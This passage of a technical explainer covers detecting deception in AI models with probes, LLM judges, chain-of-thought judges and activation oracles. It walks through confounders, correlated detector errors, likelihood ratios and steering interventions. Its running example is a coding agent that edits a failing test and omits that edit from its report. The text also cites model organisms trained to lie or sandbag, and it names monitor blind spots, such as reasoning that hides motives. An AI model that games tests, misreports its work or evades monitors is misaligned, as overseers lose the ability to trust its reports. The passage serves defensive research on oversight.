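Little of the panel's shortfall comes from some items being hard for everyone. Kohli sorted the items by how much the human annotators disagreed and simulated independent voting within each group. Difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer sorting. A shared tendency to label pairs of sentences as contradictions when they are not appears to matter more. This error made up about half of the mistaken labels on the items that all nine got wrong.

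*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the same problem in models judging which of two responses was better. Its ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their error correlation was 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Using models from different companies did not help, since leading models from different companies had about the same error correlation as models within the Gemini family.

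Retraining the same design also gives a poor second opinion. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second judge raised the panel's effective number by only 0.11.

Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be, and that 3.5 judges could not simply replace the ten. It also can't be used as an exponent for likelihood ratios. If we treat the correlation of 0.64 in the role-play model as if it applied to scores, five detectors count as 1.4 independent ones. Raising a likelihood ratio of 80 to the power 1.4 gives nearly 500, but the true likelihood ratio of the five alarms is 100. An average correlation can also hide where the errors are. When Hossain and colleagues concentrated errors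 in a subgroup of the judges, the measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable.

More accurate models tend to share more of their remaining mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models that shared a developer or an architecture agreed more often, but accurate models agreed more even after the researchers controlled for both. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

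Kim and colleagues also used one model to grade others. The grader overstated the scores of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake. Similarly, if the coding agent accepted the comment that the failing test was out of date, a language model reviewing the agent's transcript could accept it too.

### Nine probes and one innocent cause

Those panels work from text. For probes, the most detailed evidence of a shared cause comes from von Klinski and colleagues. They tested eight earlier probe designs, one of them in two versions, on material in which truth did not coincide with features that usually accompany it.

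Their main dataset has 8,916 short answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The models played 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each character received about 100 yes-or-no questions about facts its beliefs contradict, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set. Each model answered every question twice, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant. The system prompts named the character but did not dictate its answers. The researchers kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as assistants and incorrectly in character, and the first author checked them by hand.

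At first, most of the probes seemed to work, with six of the nine reaching AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the shared-persona test, the researchers therefore placed both answers after the character prompt. For example, the flat-earther says that the Earth is round in one answer and flat in the other.

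Several probes then failed. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328, so it usually rated the true answer as less honest than the false one. When the researchers placed both answers after the assistant prompt instead, the probe scored 0.991, so pasting in an answer can't explain the drop.

Von Klinski and colleagues then built three confounder tests, each of which opposes truth to one feature that may have correlated with it in the probes' training data.

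The likelihood test uses a game in which wrong answers to easy questions earn points. After many rounds, the model is more likely to produce a wrong answer than a right one, so a probe that responds to how expected the text is will favour the false answer. The persona-belief test uses a system prompt in which a character called Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, but the reply is not required to agree with her. The compliance test is the set of sums described earlier. When the prompt requires square brackets, the true answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and the false one as "[11]".

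The AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Training material of the probe | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructed honesty, Apollo version | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
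| Instructed honesty, earlier version | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-played scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
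| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the compliance test, every earlier probe scored below chance except the one built from "Are you being deceptive?", which scored 0.956. That probe's direction appears to be inverted, since it scored 0.196 on the original prompts. Reversing the direction would correct that score but lower the compliance score to 0.044.

Majority voting would make matters worse. Suppose the nine earlier probes voted on which of two answers, one true and one false, was more honest. Based on their AUROCs, the false answer would get seven of the nine votes on average, so it would win at least 60% of the time, however the probes' mistakes were related. If their votes were otherwise independent, it would win about 99% of the time. Averaging and voting remove random errors, but most of these probes lean toward the wrong answer.

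The test exaggerates what happens in ordinary use because its true answers always break the formatting rule. AUROCs also do not measure how many honest answers would exceed a strict alarm threshold. But the coding agent's missed bullet points could raise several of these probes' scores together.

The weakness also depends on the model being probed. On Gemma 3 27B, the probe trained on true and false replies to one prompt scored 0.989 on compliance, compared with 0.032 on Llama. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.990. Detectors that all fail on one model may therefore disagree on another, so their error correlation has to be measured again for each model.

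Better training data can remove a known cause. The new probe in the last row learned from simple facts in several formats, including questions where the system prompt gave an order such as "always answer with No". For each question, the training data contained both the true answer and the false one, and obeying the order always meant giving the false one. The score on compliance was 1.000 with these examples, compared with 0.105 for a very similar probe trained without them. Von Klinski and colleagues did not find the new probe's perfect results on Llama's confounder tests very surprising, since they designed the training data to separate truth from those confounders.

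An instruction to deceive can cause several detectors to make the same mistake. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 models instructed to answer either honestly or falsely. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer anyway. The probes separated those examples from honest ones just as well as they separated successful lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. They may detect an intention to deceive, or they may only recognise the prompt. If they only recognise the prompt, any number of probes trained on the same contrast could raise alarms together on a true answer.

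Kumar also found that writing styles such as pirate talk or slang made a probe on the largest model perform no better than chance. Training on four of the styles restored an average AUROC of 0.983 on four others. Like the new probe's results, this suggests that developers can correct a shared weakness once they know about it.

A detector can also learn which model wrote a text. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, 2026) examined detectors that classify embeddings (numerical summaries of text) to identify sandbagging, deliberate underperformance on a test. The detectors caught 89% of deceptive texts in an evaluation that mixed different models, but only 2% when all the texts compared came from one model. They could also tell two models' texts apart when both were honest. Five detectors trained on the same mixture could therefore agree perfectly because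 they all recognise which model wrote the text.

Lin and colleagues recommend testing detectors on such comparisons between honest outputs. For the coding agent, the company could collect two sets of honest reports, one written under the star-engineer prompt and one under a neutral prompt, and run every detector on both. Any detector that separates the two sets is responding to the role or to something that comes with it. If several detectors do, their alarms on the agent's report should not count as separate evidence.

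This check covers only causes that someone has thought to test. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confounder tests but only 0.171 on the shared-persona test. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other causes probably remain unidentified.

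## Choosing a second detector whose errors differ

Nobody can list every innocent cause of an alarm in advance, so the company should look for a second detector that has little in common with the first. Two detectors can share their training data, the layer they read, the model they run on, their input text, and the labels marking their training examples as honest or deceptive.

The table compares six candidate detectors for the coding agent's case. A detector helps rule out an innocent explanation when it would be unlikely to raise an alarm if that explanation fully accounted for the first alarm.

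| Second detector | What it shares with the first probe | Can help rule out | Cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on other data | Model, text, often the layer | A spurious correlate that the new data breaks, such as a missed formatting instruction | Role-play, if both training sets confuse it with deception |
| Probe on a follow-up question | Model and conversation | Odd wording in the flagged sentence | Role-play that continues into the follow-up answer |
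| Classifier on answer probabilities | Model, conversation, instructed lying as training material | A spurious correlate confined to the probe's layer | Role-play that changes how the model answers everything |
| Separate model reading the transcript | Visible text | Text that is merely about deception | A belief changed by the prompt |
| Chain-of-thought judge | Visible text | A belief changed by the prompt, if the reasoning states it | A trained reflex that the reasoning never mentions |
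| Activation oracle, which answers questions about activations | Model and activations | Text that is merely about deception | Role-play, if the answer comes from the prompt's wording |

### Other detectors in the same model

The simplest option is to train another probe on the same examples, using a different layer or a more elaborate design, but this may change very little. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained five designs of probe at an early and a later layer of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. When the model was instructed to convince the user of something false about itself, a plain linear probe at the later layer reached an AUROC of 0.84. When the model falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous, all five designs scored between 0.12 and 0.19 at both layers, so each usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained on half of that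 second test set, using activations from a follow-up question, reached 0.95 on the other half, which shows that the information was available.

Changing the training data can do more to make a second detector err on different cases, and a detector that does so doesn't have to be better than the first. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on the more varied material that Natarajan and colleagues developed. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive rate and the share of honest cases that raise no alarm, so 0.5 is again guessing. The median across models hardly changed, from 0.84 to 0.81, but balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B. The two probes must therefore make some different mistakes on those models.

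Training a second probe on new examples helps less if they have the same labelling errors. Cooney and colleagues had a model check one published set of Llama 3.3 70B's answers. Researchers had labelled a wrong answer in this set as a lie if Llama answered correctly in harmless contexts. The checking model disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. Two probes trained on such labels could both learn to flag correct answers that the key marks as wrong.

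A follow-up-question probe, such as the "Did you lie?" probe from Cooney and colleagues, uses the same question and possible answers in every case, so odd wording in the flagged sentence should matter less. But an agent playing a role may also answer the question in character, and on Llama this probe failed von Klinski and colleagues' shared-persona test.

The question also has to fit the suspected deception. The coding agent's report is literally true, so the agent could honestly answer that it did not lie, even if it left out the edit to mislead the user. A question about omissions would fit better, but the company would have to train and test a probe for it. Rewording the question does not produce an independent detector, because each version still depends on the same model's answer about the same conversation. Cooney and colleagues tested three versions, which asked whether the model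 had lied, whether its answer was honest, and whether its answer was truthful. Their median balanced accuracies ranged from 0.79 to 0.82.

Some models report their own behaviour inaccurately. When asked about four hidden behaviours, Llama 3.3 70B, without any special training, falsely reported having them on 17.5% to 20% of questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two recent Qwen models. Cooney and colleagues conclude that self-reports, and probes trained on labels derived from them, may be unreliable on Llama.

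A classifier on answer probabilities doesn't use activations, so it avoids errors that come from a particular layer or direction. After the response, the researchers ask 50 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie and record how much more probable "yes" is than "no" for each. A logistic classifier learns which patterns in these 50 numbers follow a lie. But the training examples still come from system prompts that tell the model to be honest or to deceive, so a prompt such as the star-engineer role could shift the answers to all 50 questions without any deception.

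### Detectors that read the text

A separate language model can read the transcript without using the agent's activations. It can recognise that a forged receipt is part of the files under examination and not a claim by the agent, and it can compare the final report with the earlier test results. But it has no direct evidence of what the agent believed, so it may misjudge the report whether it accepts or rejects the comment that the test was out of date.

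The best measurement of how a probe and a text reader differ comes from detecting harmful content, not deception. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It compares a linear probe inside Claude Sonnet 4 with two external classifiers, which are separate language models trained to read the exchange, on about 7,000 attempts by human testers to get harmful answers. The probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the larger external classifier's scores than the two external classifiers' scores had with each other, although all three were trained on the same kind of material. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging those of the two external classifiers.

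That result supports pairing a probe with a text reader, but the researchers measured the error correlation on attempted attacks, and the company needs it for harmless exchanges.

In a trial on a month of production traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the external classifier. The two scores together flagged only 0.05% of all traffic, or fewer than 1 in 100 of the exchanges passed on. Most of those exchanges were probably harmless, and if so, the second stage removed nearly all of the probe's false alarms. False alarms that pass a strict deception threshold might be harder for a second detector to rule out than those from this lax first stage.

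The evidence of a gain is weaker for deception. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) compares a text monitor that has access to a probe's token scores with one that does not, and describes the improvement as "weak but encouraging".

How a text reader is asked about deception can also matter. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings, including factual lies, deliberate underperformance and false explanations of the model's own reasoning. They asked models either "Did you lie?" or whether the AI in a transcript had lied. The third-person question gave better results across model sizes. This may be because a model playing a role avoids breaking character when asked about itself. But in the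 simplest comparison, the third-person version also let the model write out its reasoning and give a score from 1 to 100, while the direct question allowed only one letter, so the advantage may come partly from the format.

Hopkins and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect lies, training on half of the lie types and testing on the rest. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training. On new types, AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. More varied training data did not close the gap. A detector trained to recognise one kind of pretended inability did well on another, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. This suggests that the detectors learned the surface form of each setting.

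Uncertain labels complicate this result. GPT-5 changed about 25% of the original labels when it reviewed them, and Hopkins and colleagues say even their best labels are hard to trust. Some supposed lies may have been reflexes, and some prompts may have changed what the model believed. In the coding agent's case, a second detector's AUROC on its own kinds of lies is weak evidence of how well it would detect a misleading omission.

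### Reading the agent's reasoning

A chain-of-thought judge is a language model that also reads the reasoning the agent wrote before its report. Reading this reasoning is the most direct way to check whether the agent believed the comment in the code. The reasoning would support the innocent explanation if the agent wrote something like "this test is out of date, so the edit is routine", and strategic deception if the agent planned to omit the edit from its report because the user would object. If the reasoning doesn't mention the edit, the judge has little more evidence than any other reader of the transcript.

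Cooney and colleagues used GPT-5.5 Pro as the judge. It rated its confidence that the model had lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counted as an alarm. They hid the system prompt from the judge so that it could not read an instruction to lie. In the coding agent's case, hiding the prompt would also hide the star-engineer role, which is one of the innocent explanations. The company could run the judge with and without the system prompt to see whether the role changes the rating, but the two ratings would not count as separate evidence.

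The judge worked well only when it had useful reasoning to read. When models followed prompts to lie about trivia, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.98 on Kimi K2.6, compared with 0.73 for the "Did you lie?" probe. On Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write separate reasoning before answering, the judge's was only 0.53, compared with 0.84 for the Apollo probe. The best second detector therefore depends on the agent's model.

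### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

Those trivia results come from the widest comparison of deception detectors so far. Cooney and colleagues ran the chain-of-thought judge, the Apollo probe, the "Did you lie?" probe and the classifier on answer probabilities on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The test had about 5,000 examples, drawn from 64 system prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between balanced accuracy and a general index of capability.

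They then trained 13 model organisms, models with a deliberately added flaw, from two Qwen models. One kind believed the user was female. When it translated a sentence about the user's trip to a bakery into French, it chose feminine word forms and explained why in its reasoning. When the user asked directly, it again acknowledged in its reasoning that it knew the user's gender, but denied this in its answer. Other organisms deliberately made mistakes in mathematics or invented citations.

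To confirm that the organisms held the beliefs they denied, the team kept only responses whose reasoning showed the belief. They also tested some organisms on new tasks where the belief mattered but wasn't mentioned. The gender organisms used their belief in 60% of these cases on one base model and 78% on the other, and the mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions.

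The balanced accuracies were:

| Detector | Prompted lies about trivia | Gender secret set by a prompt | Trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Answer probabilities | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | 0.95–0.97 | 0.86–0.90 | 0.82 |

(The first and last columns give medians, except that the judge's trivia figures are for the two base models.)

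The middle column helps explain the failures. In that test, a system prompt told an ordinary Qwen model the user's gender and instructed it to deny knowing. The Apollo probe and the answer-probability classifier failed this test too, so training was not the only cause of their low scores on the organisms. The "Did you lie?" probe did well with the prompted secret, so its lower score on the trained version is probably due to the training.

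The judge's 0.82 is inflated because the experiment kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the belief, and those lies are the easiest to detect by reading the reasoning. An agent that had learned to keep its motive out of its reasoning could be much harder for the judge to catch, and the experiment does not measure how much harder.

The company also cannot turn the balanced accuracy of 0.82 into a likelihood ratio, because 0.82 only tells it that the true positive rate is 64 percentage points higher than the false positive rate. Rates of 65% and 1% would give a likelihood ratio of 65, while rates of 84% and 20% would give a ratio of 4.2.

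The other detectors performed poorly partly because of their thresholds. The Apollo probe's AUROC on the organisms was 0.75, so its scores still carried some information even though its alarms were almost useless. Cooney and colleagues set the thresholds of all three trained detectors on the same Alpaca replies. A threshold set on honest answers to similar questions might recover some of the lost performance.

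### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built each oracle from a copy of the model under study. They run the original model on some text and save its activations. They then write a prompt for the oracle that contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens, and add one saved vector *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at each placeholder:

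new activation = *h* + |*h*| · *v* / |*v*|

The vertical bars denote a vector's length, so the added vector always has the same length as the one already there. The oracle learns from about a million examples, which include questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, yes-or-no questions such as whether a statement is true, and requests for the words before or after a passage.

A probe gives only one fixed score, but the company could ask an oracle what the agent was trying to achieve when it wrote the flagged sentence. An answer about forged receipts would suggest that the probe had responded to the topic of the files.

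Oracles have recovered some information that a model was trained to hide. In one test, models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, where models followed a hidden instruction, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of each question and kept the one that worked better on separate validation prompts. Both tests measure how often the oracle recovers a known secret, so they do not show how often it would wrongly describe an honest agent as deceptive.

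An oracle might also answer without detecting any intention. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem called text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and answers from that text alone. If the oracle can recover the star-engineer prompt this way, it could give the same answer as a model reading the transcript, and the two answers would not be independent. The company can check by giving the same question to a model that has only the text. If the two agree as often on honest cases as on deceptive ones, the oracle adds little.

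The phrasing of a question can bias the answer too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an oracle to ask whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. Because an oracle may favour the option it read last, the researchers asked the question in both orders and averaged the results, though this does not remove every bias. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, instead of the original, can have blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle trained on the suspect agent's own activations might therefore miss what the company wants to find.

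### Measuring whether the errors differ

Comparing designs narrows the choice, but the company still has to measure how often the two detectors it picks fail on the same cases. It should choose the second detector and fix its threshold before scoring the flagged report. If it tried several detectors and kept one that raised an alarm, it would be more likely to get a false confirmation.

1. Collect honest cases that resemble the alarm. For the coding agent, these should include the fraud files, the star-engineer prompt and a missed request for bullet points. In some, all 40 tests should pass without any edit, so that the agent can write the same sentence truthfully. In others, the agent should edit a test that really is out of date and say so.
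2. Run both detectors on every case and count how often both, only one or neither raises an alarm.
3. Calculate the error correlation and the second detector's false positive rate among cases that the first has flagged, with an interval for each.
4. Collect deceptive cases of the suspected kind, here misleading omissions, and measure how many of those flagged by the first detector also set off the second.
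5. Divide the rate from step 4 by the false positive rate from step 3. The result is the likelihood ratio of a second alarm.

Suppose the company collects 1,200 independent honest cases. The first probe flags 120 of them and the second detector flags 60, including 24 that the first also flagged. If the errors were independent, both would flag about 6 cases. The error correlation is 0.23, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.32.

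The second detector's false positive rate is 5% overall, but 20% (24 out of 120) among honest cases the first probe flagged. The 95% interval for that 20% runs from about 14% to 28%. If the second detector catches 60% of the deceptive cases the first probe flagged, its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 60% / 20%, or 3. Using the overall rate of 5%, the company would have calculated a ratio of 12.

This example assumes that 1 report in 100 of this kind is deceptive and that the first probe catches 73.2% of those. The probe also flags 10% of the honest reports, so its alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 7.3 and raises the probability of deception to about 7%. The second alarm raises it to 18%. Treating the two detectors' errors as independent would have given 47%.

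The true positive rate is often the less certain of the two inputs. If the 60% comes from 18 of 30 deceptive cases, its 95% interval runs from about 42% to 75%. The likelihood ratio is 1.5 at the least favourable ends of both intervals and about 5.4 at the most favourable ends. Even this range applies only if the deceptive cases in the test resemble the deception the company is worried about.

Error correlation is useful for discarding poor candidates, but the company should not choose a detector just because its correlation is the lowest. A detector that almost never raises an alarm will share few false alarms with any other detector, but it will also catch almost no deception. The likelihood ratio accounts for both the shared false alarms and the deception caught.

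### When the second detector raises no alarm

If the second detector raises no alarm, the company might conclude that the first alarm was false. How far that is justified depends mainly on how often the second detector catches the kind of deception in question. The likelihood ratio of no alarm is

(1 − true positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate)

with both rates measured on cases that the first detector has flagged. The table assumes a 50% probability of deception before the second test and a false positive rate of 5%.

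| True positive rate of the second detector | Likelihood ratio of no alarm | Probability of deception afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 0.74 | 42.4% |
| 60% | 0.42 | 29.6% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.0% |

If a detector misses most deception, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of honesty, even if the detector rarely gives false alarms. In tests by Moustafa and colleagues, the plain linear probe at the later layer flagged 99% of the lies about the model itself but almost none of the false denials of hazardous knowledge. The absence of an alarm from that probe would be no evidence that such a denial was honest.

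A true positive rate measured on prompted lies can make the absence of an alarm look far more reassuring than it is. Suppose the Apollo probe has a false positive rate of 1%. Given its balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies, the absence of an alarm would reduce the odds of deception by a factor of about 3.4. On the trained organisms, its balanced accuracy is 0.52, which corresponds to a true positive rate of only 5%, so the absence of an alarm would barely change the odds.

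The company can make the absence of an alarm more informative by lowering the second detector's threshold. With Zhang and colleagues' falsification probe, no alarm at the 1% threshold would multiply the odds by about 0.82. At the 5% threshold, where the probe caught every misleading report, no alarm would multiply them by at most about 0.08, even allowing for the small sample. This assumes that the probe's rates hold among reports the first detector has flagged. But the probe is designed to detect false claims, so at either threshold it could easily miss the coding agent hiding the edit.

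## Intervening on the flagged representation

A second detector only adds another reading of the same case, and one innocent feature can produce both readings. An intervention instead tests whether changing the activations behind the alarm changes the coding agent's behavior. The company replays the run up to the start of the report, then has the agent write the report many times with the activations altered along the probe's direction and many times with them unaltered. If the altered reports mention the edited test more often, the omission depended at least partly on what the company altered.

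Only someone who can edit the model's activations can run this test, which for a closed model means the developer. Zhang and colleagues could score Gemini's transcripts by replaying them through a smaller open model, but intervening on the smaller model would show only what causes its own reports.

### Steering, ablation and interchange

The three standard interventions all use a direction *u*, the probe's weight vector *w* rescaled to length 1. The component of an activation *h* along *u* is *u* · *h*.

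Steering adds a fixed amount of the direction, often at one layer and at every token:

*h*′ = *h* + α*u*

The researcher chooses α, and a negative value pushes away from the deceptive side. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2-7B along a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers. On 617 questions built around common misconceptions, the model's error rate was 56% without steering, 61% with a push toward incorrect answers and 52% with an equal push toward correct ones. Steering shows that a direction can change behaviour, but not that it caused the behaviour in the flagged run, because the researcher may have pushed the model's activations much further than they move naturally.

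Ablation removes the component:

*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u*

Removing the flagged component tests whether the behaviour requires it. Later layers can write the component back, so *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) removes it at three points in every layer.

Interchange replaces the component with the one from a matched honest run:

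*h*′ = *h* + (*u* · *g* − *u* · *h*)*u*

Here *g* is the activation at the corresponding token of the honest run. The formula changes only one component of *h*, replacing it with a value the model produced in that run. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) uses this formula partly because values that never occur naturally can activate pathways the model does not otherwise use.

Suppose the component is 6 in the flagged report, 1.5 in the matched honest one, and usually between 1 and 3 in honest reports. Interchange lowers it to 1.5. Ablation lowers it to 0, which is below the honest range, so the agent might write an odd report for that reason alone. Steering with α = −4.5 would have the same effect as interchange at this token, while α = −20 would lower the component to −14.

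The choice of honest run matters too. In one candidate, all 40 tests pass without any edit, and the agent truthfully writes the same sentence as in the flagged run. The tokens of the two reports match one for one, at least until the altered report diverges, after which the company has to use an average honest value. But no test failed in that honest run, so the copied number may reflect an easy job as well as honesty. A run in which the agent edited the test and reported it would be closer to the flagged one, although its wording would differ.

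Only the model's behaviour after the intervention can show whether the model needs the ablated component. The probe's score cannot show this, because ablation at the layer the probe reads sets the score to the constant *b* for every token. The alarm therefore always stops, whatever role the component played in the model. When Cho and colleagues erased their correctness direction in five models, the detectors' AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.51. This result shows that a linear detector needs the direction, but not whether the model does.

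### Controls

A large enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes, so the company has to compare the probe's direction with others. Cho and colleagues repeated their steering with random directions of the same length, which moved the error rate by 0.8 points, compared with 9.1 points for the learned direction. Comparing with only one random direction is a weak test, because a probe direction that was no better than random would beat it half the time. It would beat all of 19 random directions 1 time in 20, and all of 99 random directions 1 time in 100.

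Random directions of equal length also tend to disturb the model too little for a fair comparison. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how strongly a model's output responds to small changes along different directions, and found the response about half as strong for random directions as for directions built from a concept. A concept direction could therefore outperform random ones only because it disturbs the model more.

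Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, correct for this by adjusting the strength of each push until it disrupts neutral text equally. For a set of neutral sentences, they compare the model's next-token probabilities without the intervention (*p*₀) and with it (*p*₁):

*K* = average of KL(*p*₀ ‖ *p*₁)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another and is zero when they are identical. In one test, the researchers pushed three models toward saying "I don't know" to trivia questions. On questions that the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction with the same *K* raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points, so part of the increase did not depend on the particular direction. Two directions that disrupt neutral text equally may still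 disrupt the task unequally, so the company should also check that the altered reports are still fluent and otherwise accurate.

Random directions can't rule out a rival concept. To test for role-play, the company could take honest reports written under the star-engineer prompt and under a neutral prompt, and use the difference between their average activations as a direction *q*, rescaled to length 1. If removing *q* makes the agent disclose the edit just as often as removing *u* does, the result gives no reason to prefer deception to role-play. The company can also remove the overlap and repeat the test with what is left of the probe's direction:

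*u* − (*u* · *q*)*q*

The fraud vocabulary and the missed bullet points need their own directions. For example, pushing the agent to write bullet points might produce a longer report that mentions the edit only because it lists more.

The unaltered reports have to come from the same software, at the same numerical precision, as the altered ones. Aamir and Bin Adil found that switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed about 1 in 10 of their labels. Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetitive loops in 13% of conversations when run on the software that let them edit activations, but in under 1% on their ordinary software. They also had to count switching to a wrong answer separately from refusing to commit to any answer, because merging the two reversed one of their comparisons. The company should likewise keep separate counts of reports that disclose the edit, reports that omit it and reports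 that are too garbled to classify.

Finally, the company should write down its prediction before it intervenes on the flagged run. It might predict that removing the component will raise the share of reports mentioning the edit from 5% to at least 20%, and that no control will raise it above 10%. With 200 independent reports in each condition, an observed rise from 5% to 20% would have a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 21 percentage points. As with a second detector, the company should first use other cases to choose the layer and strength. Sadeghi and Becker kept to a rule of this kind when they counted a 9.6% improvement over a standard steering direction in one model as a failure, because they had required at least 10%.

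### Why a probe's direction may do nothing

Nothing in a probe's training tests whether the model uses the direction that best separates the examples.

In a toy model, each activation has two numbers. Deception raises the first by 2, but the topic of the text also shifts it by a random amount. The second number records only the topic. The best classifier subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the topic, so its weights are (1, −1). The difference of class means, which is the average activation in deceptive cases minus the average in honest ones, is (2, 0). Steering along the classifier's weights would change the second number as much as the first, even though deception doesn't affect the second.

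In general, if Δμ is the difference of class means and Σ describes how activations vary together within each class, the weights that separate the classes best are proportional to

Σ⁻¹Δμ

Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between this classifier and Δμ, using

(Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹Δμ

where *I* is the identity matrix. A small λ gives something close to the classifier and a very large one gives Δμ. They built directions for truthfulness and for positive sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and compared every direction at the same disruption of neutral text. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. For steering, the order was different. The best truthfulness probe shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as Δμ did. The best sentiment probe steered about as well as Δμ, and directions in between did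 better still, by 27% to 56%, but this gain shrank or vanished when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering.

If steering along the probe's weights doesn't change the coding agent's reports, the company should repeat the test with Δμ before concluding anything about the concept.

Emneby and colleagues identify another way for a probe to latch on to directions the model doesn't use. They studied linear regression probes, which predict a number. When the underlying directions of variation are uncorrelated, such a probe gives each one the weight

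covariance with the target / (variance + λ/*n*)

where *n* is the number of examples and λ is now the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Without regularisation, a direction that hardly varies can receive an enormous weight on the strength of a tiny accidental covariance. A covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 give a weight of 10, while a direction with a covariance of 1 and a variance of 4 gets only 0.25. With λ/*n* at 0.1, the weights become about 0.01 and 0.24.

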